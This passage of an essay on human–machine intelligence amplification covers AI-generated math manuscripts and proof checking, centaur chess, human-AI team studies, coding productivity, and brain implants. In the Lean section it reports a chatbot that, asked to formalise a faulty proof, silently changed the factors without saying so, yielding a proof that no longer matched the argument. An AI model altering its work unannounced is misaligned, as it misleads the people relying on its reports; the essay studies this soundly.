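If a tool can change how people think, separating it from the thinker may seem arbitrary. Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued in *The Extended Mind* (1998) that some tools are literally parts of the mind. They imagined Inga, who hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street, and goes there. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, writes down the information he needs in a notebook he always carries. He looks up the address and goes there too. We would say that Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before she thought about it. Clark and Chalmers said the same of Otto, because his notebook serves as his memory.

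Otto's notebook qualifies as part of his mind because he always has it with him, can consult it easily, and trusts it automatically. Clark and Chalmers set these conditions to avoid including every library a person might visit. Otto also accepted the information when he wrote it down, though they were less sure that this condition was necessary.

Frederick Adams and Kenneth Aizawa objected in *The Bounds of Cognition* (2001) that connecting a thing to a process does not make it part of that process. They later joked that if it did, a pencil could think that 2 + 2 = 4 because it was connected to a mathematician. They also argued that marks in a notebook have meaning only because people agree on what they mean, whereas thoughts do not depend on such an agreement. Human memory also has peculiarities that a notebook lacks, such as recalling the beginning and end of a list better than the middle.

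The last point is weak if the notebook's function is what matters, since a person whose memory worked unusually would still have a memory. The pencil joke is a stronger objection, and Clark and Chalmers need their extra conditions to answer it. But for amplification it hardly matters who is right, because the notebook helps Otto find the museum either way, and nobody on either side thinks it is intelligent by itself.

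A language model such as AMIE does not meet all of the conditions. A doctor cannot have already accepted its latest suggestion, because the suggestion is new. The doctor could trust it automatically, as Otto trusts his notebook, but then AMIE's mistakes would go straight into the diagnosis. Checking the suggestions more carefully can catch those mistakes, but it also makes AMIE less like a part of the doctor's mind.

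Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou (2026), in *Position*, nevertheless argue that people should treat AI as part of the self, and that safety has to come from designing the person and machine as one system instead of controlling the machine from outside. They recognize that handing over judgement without structure is dangerous, and want people to keep setting goals and making value judgements. That advice is sensible, but it requires people to examine the machine's output as something separate from their own beliefs, which is hard to reconcile with treating AI as part of the self.

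### A machine that proposes and a checker that tests

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts, in 372 groups of related results, written by an unreleased model. They include a claimed proof that the number of steps needed to multiply two *n* × *n* matrices grows no faster than roughly *n*²·²⁵. The previous record exponent was about 2.37. Many manuscripts came with proofs in Lean, which software can check. This resembles Krippendorff's description of an amplifier, in which one system generates answers and another accepts or rejects them.

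People set the goal, at least in general terms. OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems, and *New Math from OpenAI* (thezvi, 2026) quotes a prompt telling it to present a full solution even if the problem was open. After that, people did very little. The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* relays a *Scientific American* report that nearly all the results came from one agent answering one prompt. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* describes exceptions, including a result on the Riemann zeta function whose write-up people edited to make it easier to read.

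Several mathematicians suspected that the model had also posed some of the problems, because the problems were so specific or contradicted what experts believed. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not answer *Scientific American*'s question about this. If the suspicion is right, people contributed even less than it seemed. This would still not show that the model has aims of its own, because a person who asks a machine for good problems has given it one more thing to select.

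The testing was far from complete. At the release, only 127 of the solved problems came with checking code, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026). OpenAI had promised to add more checks. Infobae reported that by late November about 42 per cent of the main results had a Lean proof, though the two counts may not cover the same things. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expected most of the results to be right or repairable, but thought some of the proofs would contain errors, possibly serious ones.

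Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) describes the first failure. A sign error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others depended on. According to thezvi, none of the three had a Lean proof. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that OpenAI also revised fourteen other manuscripts, and that the changes included repaired proofs and corrected claims.

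Lean would have caught the sign error if someone had translated that argument faithfully. But *Studying proof data with proof theory* (2026) points out that Lean only checks a proof against a formal statement, which may not be the claim that mathematicians had in mind. Such mismatches are common. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) mentions a public collection of 3,604 formal statements whose maintainers have accepted 511 corrections of this kind. In the *Annals* dataset, people had formalized and reviewed 50 theorems by hand, and language models then found mistakes in 11 of them.

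The proof that people read may also differ from the one that Lean checked. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, gave a chatbot a faulty argument that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. The argument wrongly factored the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², which equals −1 when *x* is 0, while the original expression equals 1. When asked to turn the argument into Lean, the chatbot used the correct factors without mentioning the change and produced a valid proof, which Lean accepted.

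Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. OpenAI had announced that proof in September, before the 722 manuscripts. In one estimate, the paper needs four extra derivatives and the Lean version needs five, but Bastounis and colleagues did not claim the paper was wrong. Hansen believes the Lean code does contain a solution, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), and OpenAI says its models may have produced two different proofs.

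Language models can read the written version, but they are less reliable checkers than Lean. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes a proof that GPT-6 Pro drafted and another OpenAI system reviewed. A refereeing program called OSVerify then found a major error. GPT-6 Pro repaired the proof, and three more reviews by OpenAI's systems found no errors, but OSVerify found another one that invalidated it. OSVerify also found a nontrivial mistake in each of eleven OpenAI preprints. Experts confirmed those mistakes, though the preprints' main conclusions still held.

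Even so, Lean weakens one of Lem's arguments. He feared that people supervising a machine cleverer than themselves could check its work only by consulting another clever machine. In mathematics, a fairly simple program can check a proof that hardly anyone understands, and people need only check that the formal statement matches what they meant. Nothing comparable exists for a diagnosis or an economic plan, because nobody can write down in advance everything that would make one correct.

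Engelbart also wanted comprehension, and the manuscripts did worse at providing it. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a colleague who tried to read the solution to one of his favourite problems and found it unintelligible. Xie (2026), in *What the Machine Invented*, used AI to read 38 of the 372 groups and extract their methods. The proof about multiplying tables turned out not to give a procedure for multiplying them.

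Xie did find reusable techniques and used one to extend a result about the size of electronic circuits, but identified no new theory comparable to the great frameworks of modern mathematics. By Carter and Nielsen's test, that is a small gain so far. It is also provisional, because nobody had peer-reviewed the manuscripts and Xie did not run any of the Lean proofs. Useful concepts may also emerge slowly as people work through the results.

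### Which amplifiers need an intelligent machine

A machine does not need to select well over a wide range to store records, calculate, draw a building from another angle or check a formal proof. This help saves preparation or makes a result more trustworthy, and the person does the rest. Good notation, which needs no machine, can also improve the person's thinking.

An amplifier needs more intelligence when it has to propose answers its user would not have found. A narrow machine is enough for one kind of problem, such as choosing a chess move. But to help with whatever problem a scientist or a doctor has, an amplifier must select well across about as wide a range of problems as the person does. Ashby and Lem wanted this kind of help. It is also the only dependable way past the limit in Licklider's log, because new notations are too rare to rely on.

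An amplifier does not need to work without a person, let alone have aims of its own. Epoch AI's *AI in math* reports that in August 2026, 25 per cent of new mathematics preprints on a large public archive acknowledged using AI, but only 6 per cent credited it with a substantial contribution to the research. Most of the mathematicians who acknowledged using AI were evidently using it as an aid.

However, a machine that can propose complete answers can usually do so without a person involved. OpenAI needed only a list of problems and a prompt to get hundreds of manuscripts from its model, and did not have to add anything like a will. A mathematician could work through the same problems with the same model, choosing the questions, rejecting weak ideas and insisting on an argument that people can follow. A machine this capable is an amplifier only while a person keeps doing those things, and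 nothing in the machine requires that.

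## Does a person with a machine do better than the machine alone?

Brooks's claim that a person with a machine can beat a machine alone is easiest to test in chess, where the rules determine who won. People, engines, and people with engines have all competed since the late 1990s. The early results supported Brooks, but engines kept improving, and it is now hard to find any way that people improve the engines' moves.

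### Chess players with engines

In 1998, a year after losing a match to IBM's computer Deep Blue, Garry Kasparov introduced Advanced Chess, in which each player could consult a chess engine during the game. According to *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (2026), a review of chess research, engines were meant to calculate and check tactics while people supplied strategic judgement and longer-term plans. Kasparov's first opponent was Veselin Topalov, whom he had beaten 4–0 in ordinary rapid games a month earlier. With engines, they drew 3–3, and Kasparov later wrote that the machines had cancelled out his advantage in calculating tactics. No engine played alone, so the match could not show whether either man improved on his engine.

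"Freestyle" chess tournaments allowed any combination of people and programs. Two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won one in 2005 using three computers, against a field that included grandmasters with their own engines. They were good at getting their programs to analyze the important positions deeply. Kasparov concluded that a weak player who worked well with a computer could beat a strong player who worked poorly with one.

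One surprising winner is weak evidence, but mixed teams also did well in other freestyle events. *Modeling the Centaur* (Shoresh, 2024) reports that these teams, known as "centaurs", outperformed both the best people and the best machines in tournaments between 2005 and 2008. The players said they had worked out where they were better than their program, even though it was stronger overall than any human.

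Shoresh tested whether a weaker chess player can help a stronger one by pairing Maia, a program that imitates human players, with Leela, an engine that learned by playing against itself. The pair had a high potential to beat either program alone, so a weaker player can contribute. But Shoresh also trained a network with no chess expertise to recognize which program had the advantage, and it did so better than an expert. Even if human-style moves are useful to an engine, a person may not be needed to decide when to play them.

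### What happened when engines improved

Once engines were strong enough, ordinary chess ability became a poorer guide to who would win, according to research that *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* reviews. Skill at choosing, configuring and tuning engines mattered more. People still contributed, but by preparing the machine that chose the moves. The review also points out that when an engine is much stronger than its user, the user has few chances to improve its moves but many to make them worse.

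Correspondence chess should be a good test of what people can still add to engines, because players have days to consider each move and may use engines. Jon Edwards, who won the world championship that ran from 2020 to 2022, writes in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* that strong events now regularly end without a single win. He took the title with only two more wins than losses, and one of his wins came from a clerical error. Hans Berliner won it in the 1960s with twelve more wins than losses. The next final after Edwards's, which ran from 2022 to 2025, ended with ten players sharing the title.

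A few years earlier, Edwards could still win through research. In 2017 he beat the reigning Russian correspondence champion with a new twelfth move he had prepared before the game. Other players and their engines had missed it because Black appears to win a piece, and only a deeper search shows that White is winning. Edwards describes the move as "human inspired and computer confirmed", which is close to the division of labour Kasparov had wanted.

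Edwards thinks the main hope left for people is slow manoeuvring in positions where the pawns are locked, because the benefit may lie too far ahead for an engine to calculate. He tried this in one game of his world final, and it took him 37 moves to make his opponent advance a pawn one step. The next step would have taken more than 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move, and the rules allow a player to claim a draw after 50 such moves. So he chose another plan, and drew on move 119.

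The players may still contribute something despite all these draws. A chess game in which neither side makes a serious mistake probably ends in a draw, so a small improvement on an engine's moves would rarely change the result. But a player who only copied a strong engine would probably draw most games too, and nobody could tell from the results whether a player had done that or had worked for months on every game.

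People can still learn from an engine whose play they cannot improve. The same chess review describes an experiment in which Schut and colleagues extracted ideas from the program AlphaZero that were missing from human games and taught them to four elite grandmasters, who played better afterwards. This passes Carter and Nielsen's test, because the players kept the new ideas after the machine was gone, but it is an improvement over the person alone, not over the machine alone.

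### When overriding a machine helps

A little arithmetic shows why a helpful person can become a harmful one without getting any worse. Suppose a machine is right with probability *a*. A person checks every answer, corrects a share *r* of the wrong ones and spoils a share *w* of the right ones. The gain over the machine alone is

*r*(1 − *a*) − *wa*,

which is positive only when *a* is below *r*/(*r* + *w*).

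This formula is the author's illustration, not a finding from any study, and the rates in the example are invented. In the example, the person corrects 40% of the machine's errors (*r* = 0.4) and changes 5% of its right answers to wrong ones (*w* = 0.05), so the limit is 0.4/0.45, or about 0.89. The last column of the table keeps *r* at 0.4 and gives the largest *w* at which the person does no harm.

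| Machine alone | Machine with this person | Right answers the person can afford to spoil |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 73% | 26.7% |
| 80% | 84% | 10% |
| 90% | 89.5% | 4.4% |
| 95% | about 92% | 2.1% |
| 99% | about 94% | 0.4% |

The person checks equally well in every row. If the machine that is 95% accurate gives 1,000 answers, 50 are wrong, and the person corrects 20 of them. But the person also changes about 48 of the 950 right answers to wrong ones, because there are so many right answers to check.

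Under the formula, a person who would score much lower than the machine can still improve its results by recognizing a few of its typical errors and leaving its other answers unchanged, as the centaur players believed they did. But when the machine is right 99% of the time, this takes great restraint, because the person can spoil only one right answer in 250.

The formula holds *r* and *w* fixed, but a better machine probably makes errors that are harder to spot, which would lower *r*. People may also learn to interfere less with a better machine, which would lower *w*. The formula leaves out the time spent checking and weights all errors equally, although a doctor might reasonably introduce several harmless errors to prevent one fatal one. It also assumes that the machine finishes a whole answer before the person does anything, so it does not cover people who choose the question or do part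 of the work themselves.

Even so, it fits some real results well. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) discuss an experiment that used the same kind of participants and the same interface for several tasks, with an AI that was right 73% of the time in each. The tasks included detecting fake hotel reviews and classifying pictures of birds.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
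| Fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Bird pictures | 81% | 73% | 90% |

On the hotel reviews, people lowered the AI's accuracy by four percentage points, so by the formula they must have changed at least 5.5% of its right answers to wrong ones. With the birds, they must have corrected at least 63% of its errors to raise accuracy from 73% to 90%. The AI alone was equally accurate on both tasks, so the difference came from what the people knew. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better than a machine at a task are also better at judging when to trust it.

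### What the averages show

The 2024 review by Vaccaro and colleagues is large enough to check whether this pattern is general. It covers 370 effects from 106 experiments in 74 papers, and each experiment measured people alone, AI alone, and the two together. The table gives the overall averages in standard deviations, with a positive number meaning that the pair did better.

| Comparison | Average difference | 95% confidence interval |
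|---|---|---|
| Pair against the person alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Pair against whichever partner was better alone | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same, when deciding | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| The same, when creating | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| The same, where the person was better alone | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The same, where the AI was better alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

Deciding means choosing from fixed options, such as whether a hotel review is fake, and creating means producing something open-ended, such as a text or a picture. Compared with the better partner working alone, pairs of a person and a machine did clearly better at creating than at deciding. But the average for creating comes from only 34 effects and its confidence interval includes zero, so it is weak evidence that pairs beat both partners at creating.

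The advantage in creative tasks may come more from how people divide the work with the AI than from creativity. Writing a report takes a few ideas and a lot of routine text, so a person can supply the ideas and leave the rest to the AI. In most of the decision experiments, the person and the AI each made the whole decision, and the person then had the final say. The formula describes this arrangement, which gives the person many chances to replace a right answer with a wrong one. Only three experiments assigned separate parts of the task to the person and the AI in advance, too few to show whether this works better.

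The comparison with the better partner is also slightly harsh on teams, because experimenters learn who did better only after everyone has finished, while a hospital or a company has to choose between people and machines beforehand. The review also left out tasks that neither a person nor an AI can do alone, where a partnership ought to be most useful.

Most of the AI systems in those experiments did not generate text or pictures. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated the analysis for generative AI, using almost entirely different studies. By 26 October 2026 they had 1,955 effects from 420 papers. Pairs did 0.53 standard deviations better than people alone. Only 171 of the effects included a score for the AI alone, and in those, pairs did 0.35 standard deviations worse than the better partner working alone.

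Generative AI has therefore not reversed the 2024 result. The loss is larger than before, but the two confidence intervals overlap, so the increase is not good evidence that pairs are doing worse. When the team removed eight outlying experiments, the loss shrank to 0.20. Peer-reviewed experiments take time to appear, so the average probably reflects the models of a year or two ago more than the newest ones.

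The newer review gives some support to dividing the work. Compared with both the person alone and the better partner, pairs did better in experiments where the person and the AI handled different parts of the task than in other experiments. Pairs also showed a larger gain over the person alone when the AI gave explanations, whereas the 2024 review found no effect of explanations. Neither result shows cause and effect, because experiments that divide the work may differ from the others in many ways.

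AI agents also did most of the reviewing for this second analysis. They searched for studies, decided which to include and extracted the numbers, while the researchers set the criteria and checked 30 papers at each stage. A model from another company rechecked random samples and agreed with 90% of the decisions on abstracts and 83% of those on full papers. Dividing the work this way is sensible for 15,495 records, but different models can make the same mistakes, and the researchers call for larger independent audits.

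A lack of feedback may explain some of the losses, as *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) argues. Someone who finds out which of their corrections were mistakes could raise *r* and lower *w* in the formula. Freestyle chess players also got feedback, because they found out after every game whether their way of working had succeeded.

### Doctors with language models

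The diagnostic experiment with AMIE is a useful check on the formula because AMIE was often wrong. Its top-ten lists missed the right diagnosis in about 124 of the 302 cases, yet clinicians who could ask it questions did worse than AMIE alone.

At that level of accuracy, AMIE should not have been very hard to improve on. Clinicians who lost 10% of its correct diagnoses would still have scored higher than AMIE alone if they had recovered more than about 15% of the ones it missed. They scored lower, so they must have either recovered very few of its misses or lost many of its correct diagnoses.

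The trial by Goh and colleagues used a machine that was stronger at its task. GPT-4 alone scored 92% in an exploratory comparison, yet access to it raised the physicians' median score by only two points. If 92% were the share of answers it got right, physicians could improve on the model only by correcting its errors at more than 11.5 times the rate at which they changed its right answers to wrong ones. The score measured the quality of the physicians' reasoning, so this is only a rough guide. But physicians who mostly accepted GPT-4's reasoning would have gained much more than two points, so those in the trial probably made too little use of it rather than relying on it too much.

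The rheumatology students are the exception. They did better with ChatGPT-4o than the model did alone. But they diagnosed only three cases each, so the result could depend on whether the model happened to make a mistake that students easily recognize.

All three experiments tested models from the GPT-4 generation, so they cannot show how doctors would do with the models of 2026. A more accurate model makes fewer errors for doctors to correct, but doctors who have used a model for two years may have learned when to trust it. The newer review by Vaccaro and colleagues drew on earlier reviews of medical studies, but its average combines results from doctors and many other kinds of participants.

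With a real patient, a doctor might also ask the question that reveals the decisive symptom. That would improve the machine's answer without the doctor having to correct it, but neither the formula nor these experiments with written cases would measure this benefit.

### Programmers with coding tools

METR, a group that measures what AI systems can do, ran a trial in early 2025 with 16 experienced open-source developers. They completed 246 tasks in mature projects they had worked on for an average of five years, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. When they could, they mostly used the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, according to the study's abstract, quoted in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% (METR, 2026).

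METR started a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers (ten of them from the first trial) and more than 800 tasks. This time AI seemed to cut task time, by 18% for the returning developers and 4% for the new ones, but both confidence intervals ranged from a clear speedup to a 9% slowdown.

METR considers these figures unreliable because developers had become unwilling to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% of those surveyed left out tasks they did not want to do without AI. One developer finished none of the tasks that had to be done without it. The trial therefore missed many of the tasks on which AI would have saved the most time, so METR thinks the real speedup was probably larger. Some developers also worked on something else while an agent ran, which made it hard to measure how long a task had taken.

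METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) says the new data "suggests that more recent AI models cause material acceleration". This claim is stronger than the intervals support, since both include zero, and it relies on METR's interviews and its reasoning about the missing tasks. That reasoning is persuasive, but it is better evidence of the direction of the change than of its size.

Time saved may also be the wrong measure, because people who have AI take on different tasks. A researcher might build an interactive display of some data only because AI makes it quick. So when METR surveyed 349 technical workers in early 2026, it asked how much more value they created with AI. But METR's first trial had shown that developers' own estimates of their gains can be quite unreliable.

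*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) used a software company's records instead of self-reports. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told its engineers to use AI to double their output within twelve months. Output was measured by the number of pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program, normally reviewed by colleagues before they are added. The records covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

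The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many, but other changes at the company may have contributed to the increase. When He and colleagues compared each developer with coworkers in the same month, they estimated that AI had raised output to 1.46 times its earlier level. Two stricter methods gave average gains from adopting AI of only about 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the usual level. The size of the gain remains uncertain, although He and colleagues argue that the stricter methods understate an effect that grows with use.

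The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, so developers were not just splitting the same work into smaller pieces. Adopting AI raised output by 44% in repositories created since 2022 but by only 12% in older ones, and the 12% increase could be due to chance. That fits METR's first trial, in which developers worked on mature projects they knew well.

Developers at the company used Cursor and Claude Code. Three stronger Claude models came out during the study, and He and colleagues could not separate their effect from that of growing use. They also call the company an unusually favourable case, because it paid for AI tools without limits and had a lot of new code. Still, together with METR's second trial, their results make it unlikely that the slowdown measured in early 2025 still applies to programming with AI.

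None of these studies had a coding agent do the same work without a developer, so they measure only the gain over the person alone. The company's records show, however, that the human part of the work shrank. By the end, about 90% of pull requests were labeled as written by AI. Pull requests had tripled while the number of reviewers had grown by half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle.

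| Share of pull requests | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

Humans approved about half of all pull requests without comment. A reviewer who approves everything corrects no errors and spoils no right answers, so *r* and *w* are both zero and the result is the same as the machine's alone. Some of the silent approvals must have followed a careful reading, but the records can't show how many.

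After people at the company began reviewing less, the share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly, and follow-up fixes did not become more common after AI-written changes. If human reviewers had been catching many serious errors, the company should have had to undo more changes. Perhaps the automated reviewers caught what people used to catch, or perhaps people had been catching little. The damage may also take longer to appear, and He and colleagues could not measure rare failures or how hard the code will be to maintain.

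### Where people still add something

People most clearly improve on a machine when they know something relevant that it doesn't. Participants who could already identify birds better than the AI raised its accuracy by 17 points. Across the studies in the 2024 review, a person and a machine together did better than either alone when the person was better than the machine to begin with. This advantage shrinks as machines improve, unless people keep learning things the machine has no access to, as a doctor does by examining a patient.

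People can also help because they make different mistakes from the machine, and this advantage can last longer. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) compared AI and human reviews of papers from *Nature* and its sister journals, with 45 scientists judging the reviews. Three AI reviewers found fault with 83.0% of the parts of a paper that a human panel criticized, but they matched only 46.3% of the panel's specific criticisms.

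Two human reviewers made the same criticism of the same part 3.4% of the time, a person and an AI 5.1% of the time, and two AI reviewers 20.9% of the time. Replacing one of three human reviewers with an AI therefore reduces the variety of criticisms very little, while replacing all three reduces it a good deal. The AI reviewers were also useful, since 81.8% of the points that only they raised were correct.

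A panel also avoids the problem in the formula, because a person can add a criticism that the AI missed without removing any of the AI's good ones. But the journal's editor then has a longer list to read and has to decide which points are right.

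## Can brain implants join people and machines more closely?

The people in those experiments typed to their machines and read the replies on a screen. Elon Musk, who founded the implant company Neuralink in 2016, thinks this connection is too slow for people to keep pace with AI. He told a conference in Dubai in 2017 that a person typing on a phone sends about ten bits a second, while computers can send a trillion. He suggested that a much faster link to the brain might help people control AI and stay useful alongside it.

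The link he wants is a brain–computer interface, a device that passes signals directly between the nervous system and a computer. Pugnet (2026), in *Phase Lock*, calls the mismatch between people and AI "the bandwidth problem" and argues that people can control AI from outside for only a few more years. After that, Pugnet expects people to lose their influence unless an interface directly couples their values and intentions to the machines. Hyperdimensional's *Humanity's Next Leap* likewise doubts that people can keep their grasp on the world without technologies that include some fusion with machines.

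This argument holds only if keyboards are slow, the implant is faster than hands and voices, and people are held back by the connection rather than by the time they take to think.

### Altman's merge

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, reached a similar conclusion for a different reason in his 2017 essay *The Merge*. He expected superhuman AI to arrive, and thought that two species that both wanted to dominate the planet would come into conflict. He called a merge "probably our best-case scenario" because it would put everyone on one team. Altman believed the merge had already begun, with phones directing what people do and search engines determining what they think. He thought it could continue through electrodes in the brain or everyone becoming close friends with a chatbot.

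If a chatbot is enough for a merge, the merge does not depend on bandwidth. Altman also didn't explain how a closer connection would give people and machines the same interests, when rival companies can communicate constantly and still compete.

In May 2026 Altman wrote that OpenAI wanted to build tools to "augment and elevate people", not entities to replace them. The Nation (2026) contrasted this with his 2017 essay, where he guessed that people might become a "biological bootloader for digital intelligence" and then fade away. But Altman had offered the merge as a way to avoid that fate, so the two statements conflict less than the magazine suggests.

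Altman has since co-founded Merge Labs in a personal capacity. OpenAI's *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026) says the company is developing interfaces with "much higher bandwidth" that combine biology, devices and AI. According to Infobae's *Nueva startup de Sam Altman de tecnología cerebral con chips* (2026), it raised $252 million and plans to use molecules and ultrasound instead of electrodes. Ultrasound can detect brain activity through changes in blood flow. But these changes lag behind the neurons' activity by a second or more, so blood flow seems a poor basis for a fast link unless the molecules can be used to detect neural activity more directly. UNIAN's *Творець ChatGPT зайнявся розробкою технології об'єднання мозку людини з ШІ* reports that a commercial product could take years or decades.

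### From neurons to a cursor

The implants in people today work with electrodes. Neurons signal with brief electrical pulses called spikes. When a paralyzed person tries to move a hand, neurons in the motor cortex, the part of the brain that controls movement, still fire even though the message never reaches the muscles. An implant turns this activity into a command in four steps:

1. Electrodes pick up the spikes. Neuralink's implant has 1,024 of them, on 64 threads that a robot sews into the motor cortex.
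2. A chip detects the spikes at each electrode and sends the data to a computer by radio.
3. A program called a decoder converts the data into a cursor movement or a letter.
4. The user sees the result on the screen and adjusts.

A simple decoder calculates a cursor's velocity by counting the spikes at each electrode over a fraction of a second, multiplying each count by a weight and adding the results. This can be written as *v* = *Wr*, where *v* is the velocity, *r* is the list of counts and *W* is a table of weights. To find the weights, engineers choose targets and ask the user to imagine moving a cursor to them. The computer then picks the weights that best reproduce those movements from the recorded spikes. Newer decoders replace *W* with a neural network, but training them still requires examples of what the user was trying to do.

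The user learns too. Tesla Mag's *Neuralink : 21 participants, des essais dans 4 pays, une voix rendue* (2026), which summarizes the company's announcements, says participants begin by trying to move a hand, but after a few minutes they no longer think about the hand and the cursor goes where they want. The person and the decoder respond to each other continually, so they are much more closely coupled than the doctors were with AMIE.

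The signals also drift from day to day, so a decoder gradually gets worse and the user has to recalibrate it. To reduce this, Neuralink trained a model on more than 50,000 hours of participants' brain activity, most of it without labels describing what they were doing. Łysoń (2026), in *50 tysięcy godzin pracy ludzkiego mózgu nauczyło Neuralink nowej sztuczki*, equates this to over 5.7 years of continuous recording. Neuralink says some users now calibrate for ten minutes a week instead of ten minutes a day. *A Generalist Intracortical Motor Decoder* (2025), an academic project, had already found that training on 2,000 hours of recordings from more than 30 monkeys and humans improved decoding on eight tasks.

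### How fast the implants are

Few people have tried these devices. Neuralink had 21 participants in January 2026 and more than 30 by November, when the US Food and Drug Administration let it begin a larger trial for people with ALS, a disease that destroys the nerves controlling movement. Silverman, in *Elon Musk's Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*, notes that permission for a trial is not approval of the implant. China went further in March, when it approved the sale of an implanted system made by the company Neuracle.

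Researchers usually measure cursor control with a grid of *N* squares, one of which lights up as the target. The rate in bits per second is

log₂(*N* − 1) × (correct clicks − wrong clicks) / seconds,

which is close to Ashby's measure of selection. Neuralink's record, announced in October 2026, is 11.32 bits a second. On a grid of 32 by 32 squares, each correct click counts for about 10 bits, so this would be slightly more than one click a second. The company puts ordinary mouse users at 8 to 10. The Indian news outlet ETV Bharat (2026) notes that nobody has independently verified that the record beats most able-bodied people. Everyday clicks also carry far less information than clicks on a large grid, since choosing one of five buttons is only 2.3 bits.

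Musk predicted in 2024 that implants would beat the world record "by orders of magnitude" in the coming years. Popular Science's *39% of electrodes work after second 'successful' human Neuralink implant* describes a 2017 Stanford study in which the best of three participants reached 3.7 bits a second. After nine years, Neuralink's record is about three times that.

Implants can also let people type. In a trial by BrainGate, a group of American universities and hospitals, two people typed by trying to move their fingers. Brown University's *Brain computer interface enables rapid communication for two people with paralysis* (2026) reports that the faster one reached 22 words a minute and got 1.6% of words wrong. Calibrating the system took as few as 30 sentences. Neuralink's participants have reached 40 words a minute by imagining finger movements, and Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience*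 (2026) gives the company's target as 140, the speed of conversation.

Other implants decode attempted speech. Stanford University's *Brain chip helps voiceless patient communicate at 62 words per minute* describes an early one, which got about a quarter of the words wrong when the vocabulary was large. Accuracy has improved greatly since then. *UC Davis brain implant lets ALS patient speak with 99% accuracy* (Constantin, 2026) describes a man who used his implant for two years without researchers present and worked full time. It has 256 electrodes, a quarter as many as Neuralink's, so more channels don't automatically mean better communication.

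For comparison, Vivek Dhakal and colleagues found in 2018 that 168,000 volunteers typed 52 words per minute on average. The last column below assumes five letters per word and only one bit per letter, because English is so predictable that a reader can guess much of it.

| Way of producing text | Words a minute | Bits a second |
|---|---|---|
| BrainGate, attempted typing | 22 | 1.8 |
| Neuralink, imagined fingers | 40 | 3.3 |
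| Average volunteer at a keyboard | 52 | 4.3 |
| Stanford, attempted speech | 62 | 5.2 |
| Fast typist | 120 | 10 |
| Neuralink's target | 140 | 11.7 |

These implants greatly help people who can't move or speak, but a healthy person would gain little or nothing from them. Even Neuralink's target would only match what most people can already do by talking.

Paradromics' *Clinical Study* claims a much higher rate, over 200 bits a second with a delay of 56 milliseconds. But the company got this figure by playing sounds to sheep and decoding from their brains which sounds they had heard. The experiment shows that the hardware can carry a lot of information, but the sheep were not trying to communicate, and a person might not be able to produce deliberate messages nearly as fast.

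### Ten bits a second

Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister, neuroscientists at the California Institute of Technology, think brain implants can't join people and machines more closely. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2025), they estimated that human behaviour carries only about ten bits a second, whatever the person is doing. A fast typist produces ten letters a second, at about one bit per letter. A champion who solves a Rubik's cube blindfolded first memorizes one of 4.3 × 10¹⁹ arrangements, which is 65 bits, in about 5.5 seconds. That is 11.8 bits a second, close to the typist's rate, which suggests that the keyboard isn't what limits the typist.

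Zheng and Meister estimate that the senses take in about a billion bits a second, so the brain discards nearly all of it. They therefore predicted that Musk's brain would communicate with a computer at about ten bits a second, and that he could just use a telephone. Neuralink's record of 11.32 bits a second fits the prediction so far, but a cursor test in which the user makes one choice at a time is unlikely to reveal a much higher limit.

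Britton Sauerbrei and Andrew Pruszynski replied in *The brain works at more than 10 bits per second* (2025) that this estimate leaves out much of what the brain does to control the body. Someone who trips has to adjust many muscles at once to stay upright, without deliberating. Sauerbrei and Pruszynski are right that the whole nervous system handles more than ten bits per second. But controlling muscles quickly is a different ability from explaining to a machine what you want, so their point supports the case for robotic limbs more than it supports Musk's argument.

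The figure also depends on how much the listener can predict. Christophe Coupé and colleagues calculated in 2019 that speech in 17 languages carries about 39 bits a second, considering only how well each syllable can be predicted from the one before. A listener who also uses the meaning of the conversation can predict more, so each syllable gives them less information. Even 39 bits a second is far below a trillion.

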